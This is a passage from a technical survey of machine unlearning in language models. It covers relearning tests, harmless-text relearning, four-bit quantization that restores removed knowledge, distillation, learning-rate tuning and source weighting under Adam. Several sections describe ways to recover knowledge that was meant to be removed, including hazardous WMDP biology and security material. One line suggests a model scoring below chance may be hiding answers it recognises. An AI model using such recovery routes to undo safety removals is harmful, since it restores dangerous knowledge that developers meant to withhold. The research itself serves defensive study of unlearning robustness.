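Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a post about the study, describes this as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery. The gap is probably real, but the table can't show its size because it has no figure for a model that never learned about these authors. Such a model would also "leak" sometimes. The judge's scores closely followed ROUGE, the measure of shared wording (correlation 0.92), and a wrong answer in the right form shares most of its words with the right one. For example, when the researchers asked about one author's parents, a florist and a game developer, a model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored that answer 0.74.

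One researcher checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the other three were invented answers that the judge had counted as leaks, and the third was a real leak that scored 0.19, just under the threshold. The team picked the ten answers for variety, and ten are too few to estimate an error rate.

The study's main example is also weak. A SimNPO model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Other answers are much harder to guess and clearly show that some of the information survived. An AltPO model said that he had won the Prix Goncourt, and an NPO model repeated, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing.

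Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of answers (33 of 1,116). But these were plain questions, and Gupta and colleagues scored the answers differently, counting a leak when the ROUGE score was above 0.3. They warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. They also tested only one small model on invented facts, so the rates may not hold for larger models or real people's records.

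### Training the model a little further

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model on more text and measure how fast the removed information returns. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, explain the reasoning by analogy with ordinary training. A model that has already learned something relevant to a new task usually learns the task faster than a fresh model, even if both start with the same accuracy. An unlearned model that relearns the information quickly may therefore have retained knowledge that doesn't show in its answers.

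They turn this into a number by adding up the model's remaining error over K steps of relearning:

delay = Σ (error after t steps − lowest error the model can reach), for t = 0 to K

Suppose two models both start with an error 0.8 above the lowest error. The first model's gap falls to 0.2, then 0.05, then zero, so its delay, the sum of the gaps, is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.05. The second model's gap shrinks by 0.2 at each step, so its delay is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2. The first model probably still had much of the information, because its delay is shorter.

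Tran and Woo's unlearning method uses gradient ascent on the forget set and random noise in the parameters to make this delay as long as possible. But a longer delay isn't always better. In the one-parameter example, ten steps of gradient ascent took the guess to about −13, while the model retrained without A guessed 0.2. The unlearned model needs longer to relearn A's answer of 10, but its guess is far from the retrained model's. A relearning test should therefore compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, as Dorna and colleagues do.

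Where there is no reference, the test has a basic difficulty: training a model on a fact teaches it the fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way round this. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model from which someone had truly removed the date should have come out no different, apart from the chance variation in any training run. In symbols,

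I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the trained parameters, U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is the mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity tells you anything about the other.

They estimate this as follows:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Make the model unlearn all five groups.
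3. Train it again on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The four groups contain nothing about the fifth, so any improvement on the fifth must come from information the model still had. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after the extra training, divided by the original model's accuracy on that group after the same training.

Deeb and Roger used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. A model that knows none of the facts still has a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess at the multiple-choice questions. If the original model scores 65% and guessing scores 25%, that rate is 38%. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. An RMU model could still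 recover the removed facts even after its score on the material it was meant to keep had dropped to 25%.

The result was different for facts the model had only just learned. Deeb and Roger taught it random birthdays in a short fine-tuning run and then removed them. After removal by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, recovery rates were below 35%, not far from guessing, although RMU's stayed high. They suspect that a short run changes a model only superficially and is easier to undo. If so, TOFU and MUSE, which teach models their forget sets this way, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from the original training. Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset, so this is a reason for caution with those benchmarks rather than a measured bias.

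### Why harmless text can restore it

Further training can restore removed information even when the training text contains none of it. Researchers had mostly attributed this to similarity of topic, so that text about Harry Potter's world, for example, might revive forgotten passages of the novels. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that an influential comparison behind this explanation had trained models for more steps on some of the closely related texts than on the unrelated ones. When they used the same number of steps for every text and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the characters.

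They suggest that sentence form matters more. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then trained some models further on other facts about the same authors and others on questions about different authors' names, phrased like the forgotten questions. They then tested whether the models could again give the forgotten authors' full names. The similarly phrased questions consistently brought back more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other facts restored no names, while the questions restored names after only a few updates.

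The likely reason is that most words in a typical TOFU answer belong to a template. In "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City is…", only the name at the end is private. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning raised the loss on the template more than on the name. When the model relearns the template from harmless text, the name comes back too. The token weights used by Yüce and colleagues should help, because they concentrate the forgetting on words that carry facts.

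As a remedy, Yoon, Hong and colleagues have another language model rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning begins. After 50 unlearning steps on the rewritten questions, no names came back during relearning. The model also kept more of what it was meant to keep, because it needed fewer steps to forget. Its average score on the retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still poor. The developer has to pay for the rewriting and check that the new questions still mean the same thing.

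This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They can refuse uploads that mention a removed subject, but they can hardly refuse every text that shares a sentence pattern with such an upload.

Two other studies looked inside the models. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, call these the dominant and minor components. They found that unlearning mostly shifts activations along the dominant ones, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that shift. A simplified analysis gives the share that relearning reverses as

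share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for one direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change there. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses about 3% in the same time. Ordinary unlearning therefore makes most of its changes where they are easiest to undo.

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about layers. Most of the 19 methods it tested had changed mainly the last layers and left the earlier ones largely unchanged, which the researchers call shallow forgetting. They tried to recover personal details from the emails of the energy company Enron, first by asking for the details, then by including examples in the prompt, and finally by fine-tuning. When they constrained several layers at once, fine-tuning recovered 30.4% of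 the details, and the model stayed more useful than one treated with RMU.

A large change to the parameters does not by itself prevent removed knowledge from being recovered. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that such a change can fall on parameters that matter mainly for retained knowledge, which makes the model worse without making the removed knowledge any harder to recover. A smaller change to the parameters that the forget set depends on can protect better against recovery.

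### Rounding the parameters

Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can accidentally undo unlearning. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, with retain losses, on the news articles and Harry Potter novels from MUSE. At full precision, the models still had an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After rounding to four bits, they had 83%, without any further training or specially written prompts.

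The arithmetic of rounding explains it. With N bits, a common scheme replaces each parameter w by

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest |w|) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest parameter in a group is 1, then Δ is 0.125 at four bits. Suppose unlearning moved one parameter from 0.300 to 0.301. Both values round to 0.25, so the change disappears. At eight bits Δ is about 0.0078, and the two values round to 0.297 and 0.305, so the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that if rounding erases the changes to enough parameters, the compressed unlearned model is practically the same as the compressed original.

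Unlearning is vulnerable to rounding of the model's weights because developers keep its changes small to protect the model's other knowledge. Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage to that knowledge.

One response is to freeze the original parameters during unlearning and train only adapters. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that this makes unlearned models less sensitive to four-bit rounding, but the benefit is uneven. With gradient ascent and a retain loss on the Harry Potter novels, rounding reduced usefulness from 61.9 to 53.2 with adapters and from 68.7 to 53.8 without them. The drop is smaller mainly because the model with adapters was less useful to begin with. The adapters moved the privacy-leakage score from −23.7 to −3.8, much closer to the ideal of zero. On the news articles, the rounded model scored 48.2 for knowledge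 of the forget set with or without adapters.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) has a better result on the same news articles. After four-bit rounding, its model scored 28.8 on questions about the forget set, below the retrained reference's 33.1 in the MUSE benchmark. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), which changes only selected layers, finds that models generally retain more of the forget set at four bits than at eight.

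### Unlearning that is meant to last

Several methods from 2026 aim to make relearning slower. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests one on Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model from the original RMU experiments, using WMDP's biology questions. After ordinary NPO, the model answered 26% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Relearning on 60 samples raised this to 63%, Zephyr's score before unlearning. With the added protection, the same relearning raised the score only to 36%.

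Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), adjusts the forgetting loss so that it acts on the minor components instead of the dominant ones. They tested it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with Deeb and Roger's design, in which the relearning facts and the test facts don't overlap. In the table, "MLP Breaking" is a method that makes the outputs of certain layers on the forget set as different as possible from the originals, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters the dominant components out of each update.

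| Method | Computer-security score after unlearning | Score after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The best combination recovered very little of the removed information and lowered general knowledge by less than half a point. It did even better on the biology questions, where its score rose only from 22.8 to 26.4 after relearning. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU by itself barely helped RMU and lowered the model's MMLU score further. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that MCU cut the rise during relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher starting score. The score of 20.2 before relearning is also a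 little suspicious, since a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. A model that scores lower may be avoiding right answers it can still recognise.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes the optimiser to update each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. It also puts a model that was never trained on the forget set through the same relearning, a comparison many of these studies lack. That model remains unable to complete the removed answers, and the new version of NPO stays close to it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after unlearning. This stage reduced recovery from both harmful and harmless fine-tuning and made it easier for the model to learn an unrelated task, so it didn't simply make the model hard to train. Recovery still grew as the relearning data included more of the forget set.

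Resistance to one kind of recovery doesn't imply resistance to another. *BLADE* (2026) held up well against reworded questions and other prompt-based attacks, but less well when someone could fine-tune the model on the forget set. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) likewise finds relearning much more damaging than prompt-based attacks. Xiao and colleagues tested neither prompt-based attacks nor quantization.

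### Teaching a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model was the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate it until the two gave almost identical outputs on both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

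They also trained a third model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the English-only one. It gave the same outputs and learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The two imitators had the same teacher and behaved nearly the same, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean had to come from their starting parameters.

This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an existing method, then trains a fresh model to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs, which is called distillation. The fresh model has no access to knowledge that remains in the suppressed model but doesn't show in its outputs. In tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, the fresh models relearned far more slowly than the suppressed ones, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends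 on the suppressed model. The unlearning method RMU suppressed multiplication and division less cleanly than another method and did more damage to addition and subtraction, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh model takes a great deal of computing, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

w_damaged = (1 − α) · w_suppressed + α · β · noise

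Here α sets how much of the old model to wipe out, and β the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the model starts again from random numbers. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it recovers its useful abilities. More damage makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing.

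A saving of 20–40% isn't much compared with a clean retraining. The larger saving is in labelling, because the developer needs to label only 0.01% of the training data instead of searching all of it for unwanted material. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so unlearning first adds little work for them.

The method worked less well on a realistic task. When Lee, Foote and colleagues tested it on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model using WMDP, relearning became slower, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. They may be right, but testing this would take a larger budget.

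Distillation also does not achieve exact unlearning. The fresh model learns from a teacher that was trained on the forget set, and the teacher's outputs have not been proven free of traces of that data.

### What a failed attempt shows

If someone recovers a fact that they could neither have guessed nor put back themselves, the model still held it. Failing to recover it shows only that one attempt, with one budget, didn't work. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had protected against fine-tuning. They searched widely over training settings and found that the protected model did as well as the original model given the same training. Testing only a few standard settings might have made the protection look sound.

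Deeb and Roger's own test can also miss information that is still in the model. It works because most methods hide many facts in the same way, so uncovering some of them uncovers the rest. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on four groups of facts might not recover the fifth, even if every fact were still there. When they built a model to hide birthdays selectively, retraining still raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%, but they don't know whether this would hold for less artificial cases.

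A model can pass the relearning test while still containing the removed information. In the model that stores each document in its own neurons, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the neurons that held Harry Potter, then trained the model on a little of the text. It relearned the novels at about the same speed as a model that had never read them, whereas an ordinary model that had undergone unlearning recovered them within a few steps. Yet switching the neurons back on would have restored the novels without any training.

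How much recovery matters depends on why the developer wanted the information removed. Making recovery slow and expensive may be enough to keep dangerous knowledge from most people, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge. A patient who wants her records erased needs stronger evidence than failed attempts to recover them, and that evidence has to come from how the developer trained the model.

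## How much does unlearning depend on the learning rate?

Every unlearning method that trains the model needs a learning rate. If the rate is too low, the unwanted information stays, and if it is too high, the model loses other abilities. Wang, Li and colleagues call these outcomes under-unlearning and over-unlearning. They point out that one model can have both problems, since under-unlearning concerns the forget set and over-unlearning concerns the retain set. A developer can also remove information by adjusting the learning rate, without any special loss function.

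### Letting the forget set fade

The simplest way to unlearn is to keep training the finished model on the retain set alone, usually with a large learning rate. This means setting λ_F to zero in the combined loss J, which removes the forget-set term. The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge while they train on something else.

Suppose the one-parameter model has trained on A (answer 10) and B (answer 2) until its guess settled at 6. A model retrained only on B would settle at 2. Each further step on B multiplies the distance from 2 by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. After ten steps at a rate of 0.1, the guess is still about 3.4, but at a rate of 0.5 it is 2.004. At rates above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the guess diverges.

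A large network is harder to change by training on the retain set. It usually fits that set well already, so the gradients are small and a low learning rate barely changes the parameters. A high rate moves the parameters away from the solution they had reached, and the model then converges again without the forget set influencing the result.

But these updates reach only the parameters that the retain set uses. In the linear model that Guo and colleagues imagined, each training example has its own parameter. The retain set's gradient for a deleted example's parameter is zero, and zero times any learning rate is still zero. (A penalty on large parameters would gradually shrink it.)

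Researchers use this kind of fine-tuning as a lower baseline, because a method that uses the forget set should do better than one that ignores it. The organisers of Google's 2023 unlearning challenge also used it as a baseline. Nearly 1,200 teams took part, and *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) found that the best entries outperformed existing algorithms. The winning entries still needed tuning. *When unlearning is free* (2025) re-ran the top three and searched for a suitable learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data) for each.

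### Random and deliberately hard forget sets

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, compared nine approximate methods with retraining on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first removed a random 10% of the training photographs, then another 10% chosen to be as hard to forget as possible. To find the harder set, they repeatedly unlearned a candidate set and adjusted it towards photographs that the unlearned model still classified well.

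The table shows how many forget-set photographs each model got wrong, how many a membership-inference attack classified as unseen, and how accurate the model was on new photographs. SalUn trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set and updates only some of the parameters.

| Forget set | Method | Errors on forget set | Judged unseen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Retraining | 5.3% | 12.9% | 94.4% |
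| Random | Fine-tuning | 5.1% | 11.0% | 91.0% |
| Random | SalUn | 1.5% | 16.2% | 94.0% |
| Hard | Retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |
| Hard | Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.6% |
| Hard | SalUn | 1.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

On the random set, fine-tuning, the lower baseline, came close to the retrained reference on both measures of forgetting but lost more than three points of test accuracy. Its average gap from the reference, across these three measures and retain-set accuracy, was 2.0 points. Of the other eight methods, only SalUn did better, at 1.9. Fine-tuning did less well when the forget set was 1% of the data, making errors on 8.9% of the forgotten photographs, compared with 5.9% for the retrained model, and losing 4.6 points of test accuracy.

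The retrained model classified every photograph in the hard set correctly, although it had never seen any of them. The photographs are so typical of their categories that the model can learn to recognise them from the other 90% of the data. Fine-tuning matched this result, but a model that had forgotten nothing would probably have matched it too, so the match is only weak evidence for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only the last layer, which had caused almost no forgetting on the random set, came closer to the retrained model than any other method. SalUn made almost all the photographs look unseen, which a tester without a retrained model for comparison might have mistaken for excellent forgetting.

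Fine-tuning took 10 epochs and retraining took 182, so a developer who tries 18 learning rates trains for nearly as many epochs as retraining requires. Fan and colleagues searched for the best rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, a thousandfold range. To choose the rate that comes closest to the retrained reference, a developer would also have to train that reference, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

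### Finding a rate that works

Methods with a forgetting loss depend on the learning rate just as much. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with five others: gradient ascent, two variants with retain losses, DPO and NPO. They found all five highly sensitive to the learning rate and had to tune each one separately for every model and dataset. They set a minimum score on the retain set, then chose the rate that produced the most forgetting without going below it.

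This is a sensible way to choose a rate for suppression, but it can push a model past the retrained reference. Shen and colleagues rated models with a deviation score:

deviation = 100 × √(f² + (1 − r)²)

Here f and r measure how many words the model's answers share with the correct answers on the forget set and the retain set. A lower score is better. On a benchmark of invented contracts, a retrained Llama 2 model scored 34.1, while LUNAR, which trains a model to say that it can't answer, scored 7.8. A retrained model's made-up contract dates can share words with the real ones, which raises its score, so a developer who tunes the learning rate to minimise this score is not aiming for the model that retraining would produce.

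A learning rate low enough to protect the retain set may also change the weights so little that rounding erases the changes. LUNAR makes large changes to a few weight matrices instead of small changes to most of them. After four-bit rounding, the word overlap on forgotten contracts rose from 0.007 to 0.167 with Llama 2 and stayed at 0.060 with Gemma.

*UnlearningSoup* reports that finding the best settings took up to seven training runs, and that moving to another model or dataset took another six. The training loss was little help in tuning because it changed steadily in one direction throughout a run, while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse.

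The proposed alternative is to average parameters. The developer trains two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed, and mixes the better one with the original:

w_mixed = (1 − a) · w_original + a · w_unlearned

They try a few values of a, keep the best mixture, and then mix that with the second unlearned model in the same way. Each mixture takes almost no time to make and little time to test. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one NPO run took about 20 minutes, while a quick test on one measure took three seconds. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the whole search took 2.5 processor-hours instead of 8.4, and the selected model scored slightly higher than the best model from seven rounds of tuning.

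The coefficient *a* lets the developer adjust the strength of unlearning after training, when a change takes seconds instead of another run. It also makes the learning rate less critical. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model, starting from two models trained at different learning rates gave a score of 7.69, compared with 7.78 for two that differed only in their seed. But mixing in the original model also brings back parameters that the forget set helped to shape. The search uses a deviation score much like LUNAR's and has no retrained model for comparison, so it can't show whether the mixture is any closer to one. The search also needs reasonably good unlearned models to start from.

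### An attempt to remove reasoning skill

A mathematical skill is harder to separate from the rest of a model than a fact about an invented author. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems, first with worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They then used gradient ascent to make the model worse at geometry, number theory, and counting and probability, while trying to preserve its other mathematical skills.

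Some runs updated all the parameters, and others updated only 96 of the 112 weight matrices in the attention layers. The 96 were chosen by a score based mainly on how much reinforcement learning had changed each matrix and how closely that change lined up with the gradient on the forget set. Each run lasted 50 steps. The table gives the number of correct answers, out of 150 in the forget set, 200 in other areas of mathematics and 256 word problems.

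| Learning rate | All parameters: forget set | Other areas | Word problems | Selected matrices: forget set | Other areas | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 188 | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 42 | 80 | 184 | 41 | 79 | 188 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 | 56 | 172 | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 7 | 13 | 37 | 78 | 185 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 71 | 182 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 58 |

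When all parameters could change, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ did almost nothing and 7 × 10⁻⁶ destroyed the model. The usable range was wider when only the selected matrices could change. Raising the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ then reduced correct answers on the forget set from 41 to 28, but it also reduced correct answers by eight in other areas and by six on word problems.

Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the run at the middle rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, with three random seeds, the model solved 37, 37 and 41 of the forget-set problems. The 41 at the lowest rate is within that range, while the 28 is well outside it. Zhou and colleagues report that the drop from 45 to 37 is statistically significant (p = 0.0078), but their test accounts only for the choice of problems, not the choice of seed. For the seed that ended at 41, the same test could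 not give a p-value below 0.125.

The selected run removed more than reinforcement learning had added. The model solved 43 of the forget-set problems before reinforcement learning, 45 after it, and 37 in the selected run. None of this fine-tuning used problems from the forget set, so the experiment suppresses a skill rather than removing the influence of particular training data.

The choice of parameters mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ with all parameters, NPO and SimNPO did about as much damage as gradient ascent, leaving 54 correct answers in other areas while gradient ascent left 56. In NPO's case, this may be because its brake has little effect until the model has forgotten a good deal. When only the selected matrices were updated, all three losses left between 75 and 80. The difference barely showed on a test of general knowledge, where the model scored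 37.7% after selective gradient ascent and 37.6% after the full version.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that it matters which matrices they update, not how many, but their evidence only partly supports this. The model still gave 44 correct answers on the forget set whether they updated the 64 lowest-ranked matrices or the 32 highest-ranked ones. When they updated random sets of 96, the model solved 182 to 186 word problems, compared with 190 for the ranked set, at a similar level of forgetting. The ranking may help a little, but much of the benefit probably comes from leaving everything outside the attention layers unchanged.

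The best rate didn't carry over to a second model, Qwen3. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the selective method didn't reduce Qwen3's score on the forget set at all, so Zhou and colleagues raised the rate to 8 × 10⁻⁶. The higher rate reduced correct answers on the forget set from 41 to 32, but it also reduced those in other areas from 74 to 57.

### Smaller steps to protect old skills

Most developers who fine-tune a model want to avoid the forgetting that retain-set training relies on. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, change the learning rate during training to prevent it. They start from a limit on how much one step can raise the loss on old material:

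increase in old loss ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

Here L is the current loss on the new material, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the model. The argument has two steps:

1. A training step moves the parameters by η times the length of the gradient, so it can change the probability of old text only by an amount that depends on that product.
2. The gradient comes from the gap between the model's predictions and the right answers, and its length is at most a constant times √L.

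Their method, FINCH, therefore sets the rate to

η = κ / √L

where κ is a constant, which keeps the main term of the limit the same at every step. When the loss is 4, the rate is half what it is at a loss of 1, and when the loss falls to 0.25, the rate doubles. In practice, they use a running average of the loss and put a cap on the rate.

One of their tests uses TOFU as new information for a model to learn, the opposite of its use in unlearning research. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including the average change on four tests of general ability.

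| Training | Accuracy on the invented authors | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Small fixed rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

With a small fixed rate, the model kept most of its old skills but learned much less of the new material. FINCH avoided that trade-off in these experiments. Over six combinations of model and task, Prashant and colleagues report 93% less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning. In that figure, gains on some tests cancel losses on others. Llama-3-8B, for example, lost 4.2 points on one common-sense test and gained 2.2 on another. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used an Adam-type optimiser. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters.

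The same limit helps to explain why unlearning by fine-tuning needs a large learning rate. After ordinary training, the loss L on the retain set may be very low. If L is 0.01, then √L is 0.1, and the rate must be ten times as high as at a loss of 1 to allow the same amount of forgetting per step. The limit applies equally to everything the model learned earlier, so a higher rate also lets the model forget other knowledge that the retain sample doesn't cover.

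### What a single rate cannot select

Doubling the learning rate doubles the change that a plain gradient step makes to every parameter, but the data and the loss still determine the direction of that change. Over many steps, a higher rate may leave the model with different parameters, but the developer cannot use the rate to target one fact.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, targeted what the model forgets by reweighting the loss instead. They hand-labelled the words in TOFU that carry the facts and gave them more weight. They also tried reducing each word's weight as the model forgets it, as in weighted gradient ascent. With Llama 2, combining the two methods preserved more of the retained text than either alone, though reducing the weights by itself removed slightly more of the forget set.

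Those weights work because someone had already decided which words mattered. A developer can similarly set a different learning rate for each group of parameters or each source of data, but can't tell from the rates which group or source holds the unwanted information.

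## Can training give less weight to less trusted sources?

A developer who trusts an encyclopedia more than an anonymous forum can train on both and let the forum change the model less. Each training step then has one more factor:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × source weight × gradient

In symbols, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · a_s · ∇L(wₜ, xₜ), where s is the source of the example xₜ and a_s is that source's weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, and a weight of 0 leaves the source out.

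In plain gradient descent, a developer can apply the weight to the learning rate, the gradient or the loss with the same result, because the gradient of a_s · L is a_s · ∇L. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight a_s of 0.2 and a gradient of 5, the parameter moves by 0.1 in all three cases. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights the subject areas in a language model's training data and describes each weight as giving an area its own learning rate.

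Batches usually mix several sources, but a batch has only one learning rate. The developer then has to weight the losses, and the step becomes

−η · Σ f_s · a_s · g_s

where f_s is the fraction of the batch that comes from source s, and g_s is the average gradient on that fraction.

A developer can also reduce a source's influence by training on fewer of its documents. At any given point in training, a website contributes the same amount to the average step whether the developer gives it a weight of 0.1 or keeps a random tenth of its pages, although sampling makes the contribution noisier. But weighting lets every page influence the model a little, whereas sampling leaves nine out of ten pages with no influence, which matters a great deal to a person named on an omitted page.

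### Why the weight can vanish under Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

v ← 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g²

step = −η · m / √v

(The full version also corrects for the averages' starting at zero and adds a tiny number to the denominator.)

If the developer multiplies every gradient by the same factor, m and √v both change by that factor, so it cancels in m/√v. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on one doubtful forum and multiplies the loss by 0.1. Without that weight, a parameter whose gradient stays at 2 would have m = 2 and v = 4, and would move by η at each step. Multiplying the loss by 0.1 changes m to 0.2 and v to 0.04, so the parameter still moves by η. To make the steps smaller, the developer has to lower η, which multiplies m/√v.

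When trusted and distrusted sources alternate, their relative influence matches the chosen weight, but Adam enlarges the steps from both. If the gradients from both have a typical size of 1 and the distrusted source has a weight of 0.1, √v falls from 1 to √((1 + 0.01)/2), or about 0.71, and every step grows by a factor of about 1.4. A distrusted gradient then counts for 0.14 instead of 0.1, and a trusted one for 1.4 instead of 1.

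That ratio holds only for parameters that both sources move. Adam divides separately for each parameter, so if all of a parameter's gradients come from the distrusted source, the factor cancels. In the linear model that Guo and colleagues imagined, where every example has its own parameter, lowering the source's weight would have almost no effect unless the weight reached zero. Sources share most of the parameters in a real network, so the cancellation is only partial. But it should be strongest for material that resembles nothing else in the data, which may well include a distrusted source's stranger claims.

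Lowering the learning rate only for distrusted batches is a poor way around this problem. Only a tenth of a batch's gradient takes effect in its own step, while the rest stays in Adam's running average, m, and takes effect over later steps. If the developer cuts η to a tenth for one distrusted batch and restores it for the trusted batches that follow, the distrusted batch keeps 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9, or 91%, of its influence. Under Adam, a developer should therefore weight the losses when mixing sources and lower the learning rate when training on a single source.

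### Loss Adapted Plasticity

The developer also has to choose the weights. *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to compute them during training when the developer knows each example's source but not which sources are reliable. Knowing the source helps a lot. If one of ten equally large sources has half its labels wrong and the others have no errors, a random example has a 5% chance of being wrong, but an example from the bad source has a 50% chance.

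Their method, Loss Adapted Plasticity (LAP), relies on a common finding about neural networks, which tend to learn the patterns in correct examples first and memorise the wrong examples later. Early in training, a source with many errors should therefore have a higher loss than the others. LAP works as follows:

1. Start a counter, C, at zero for every source, and keep each source's last 25 losses.
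2. When a batch contains examples from a source, average that source's stored losses. Average the other sources' losses too, counting each source according to its current weight.
3. If the source's average is more than 0.8 standard deviations above the average of the others, add 1 to its counter. Otherwise subtract 1, but never go below zero.
4. Set the source's weight to 1 − tanh²(0.005 × C).
5. Multiply the source's gradient by this weight.

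The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the weight falls from 1 towards 0:

| Counter C | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.07 |

The curve is almost flat near zero, so a few unlucky batches barely affect a clean source. If the losses of clean sources follow a normal distribution, a clean source exceeds the threshold by chance about 21% of the time. The rest of the time it stays below the threshold, which brings the counter back down.

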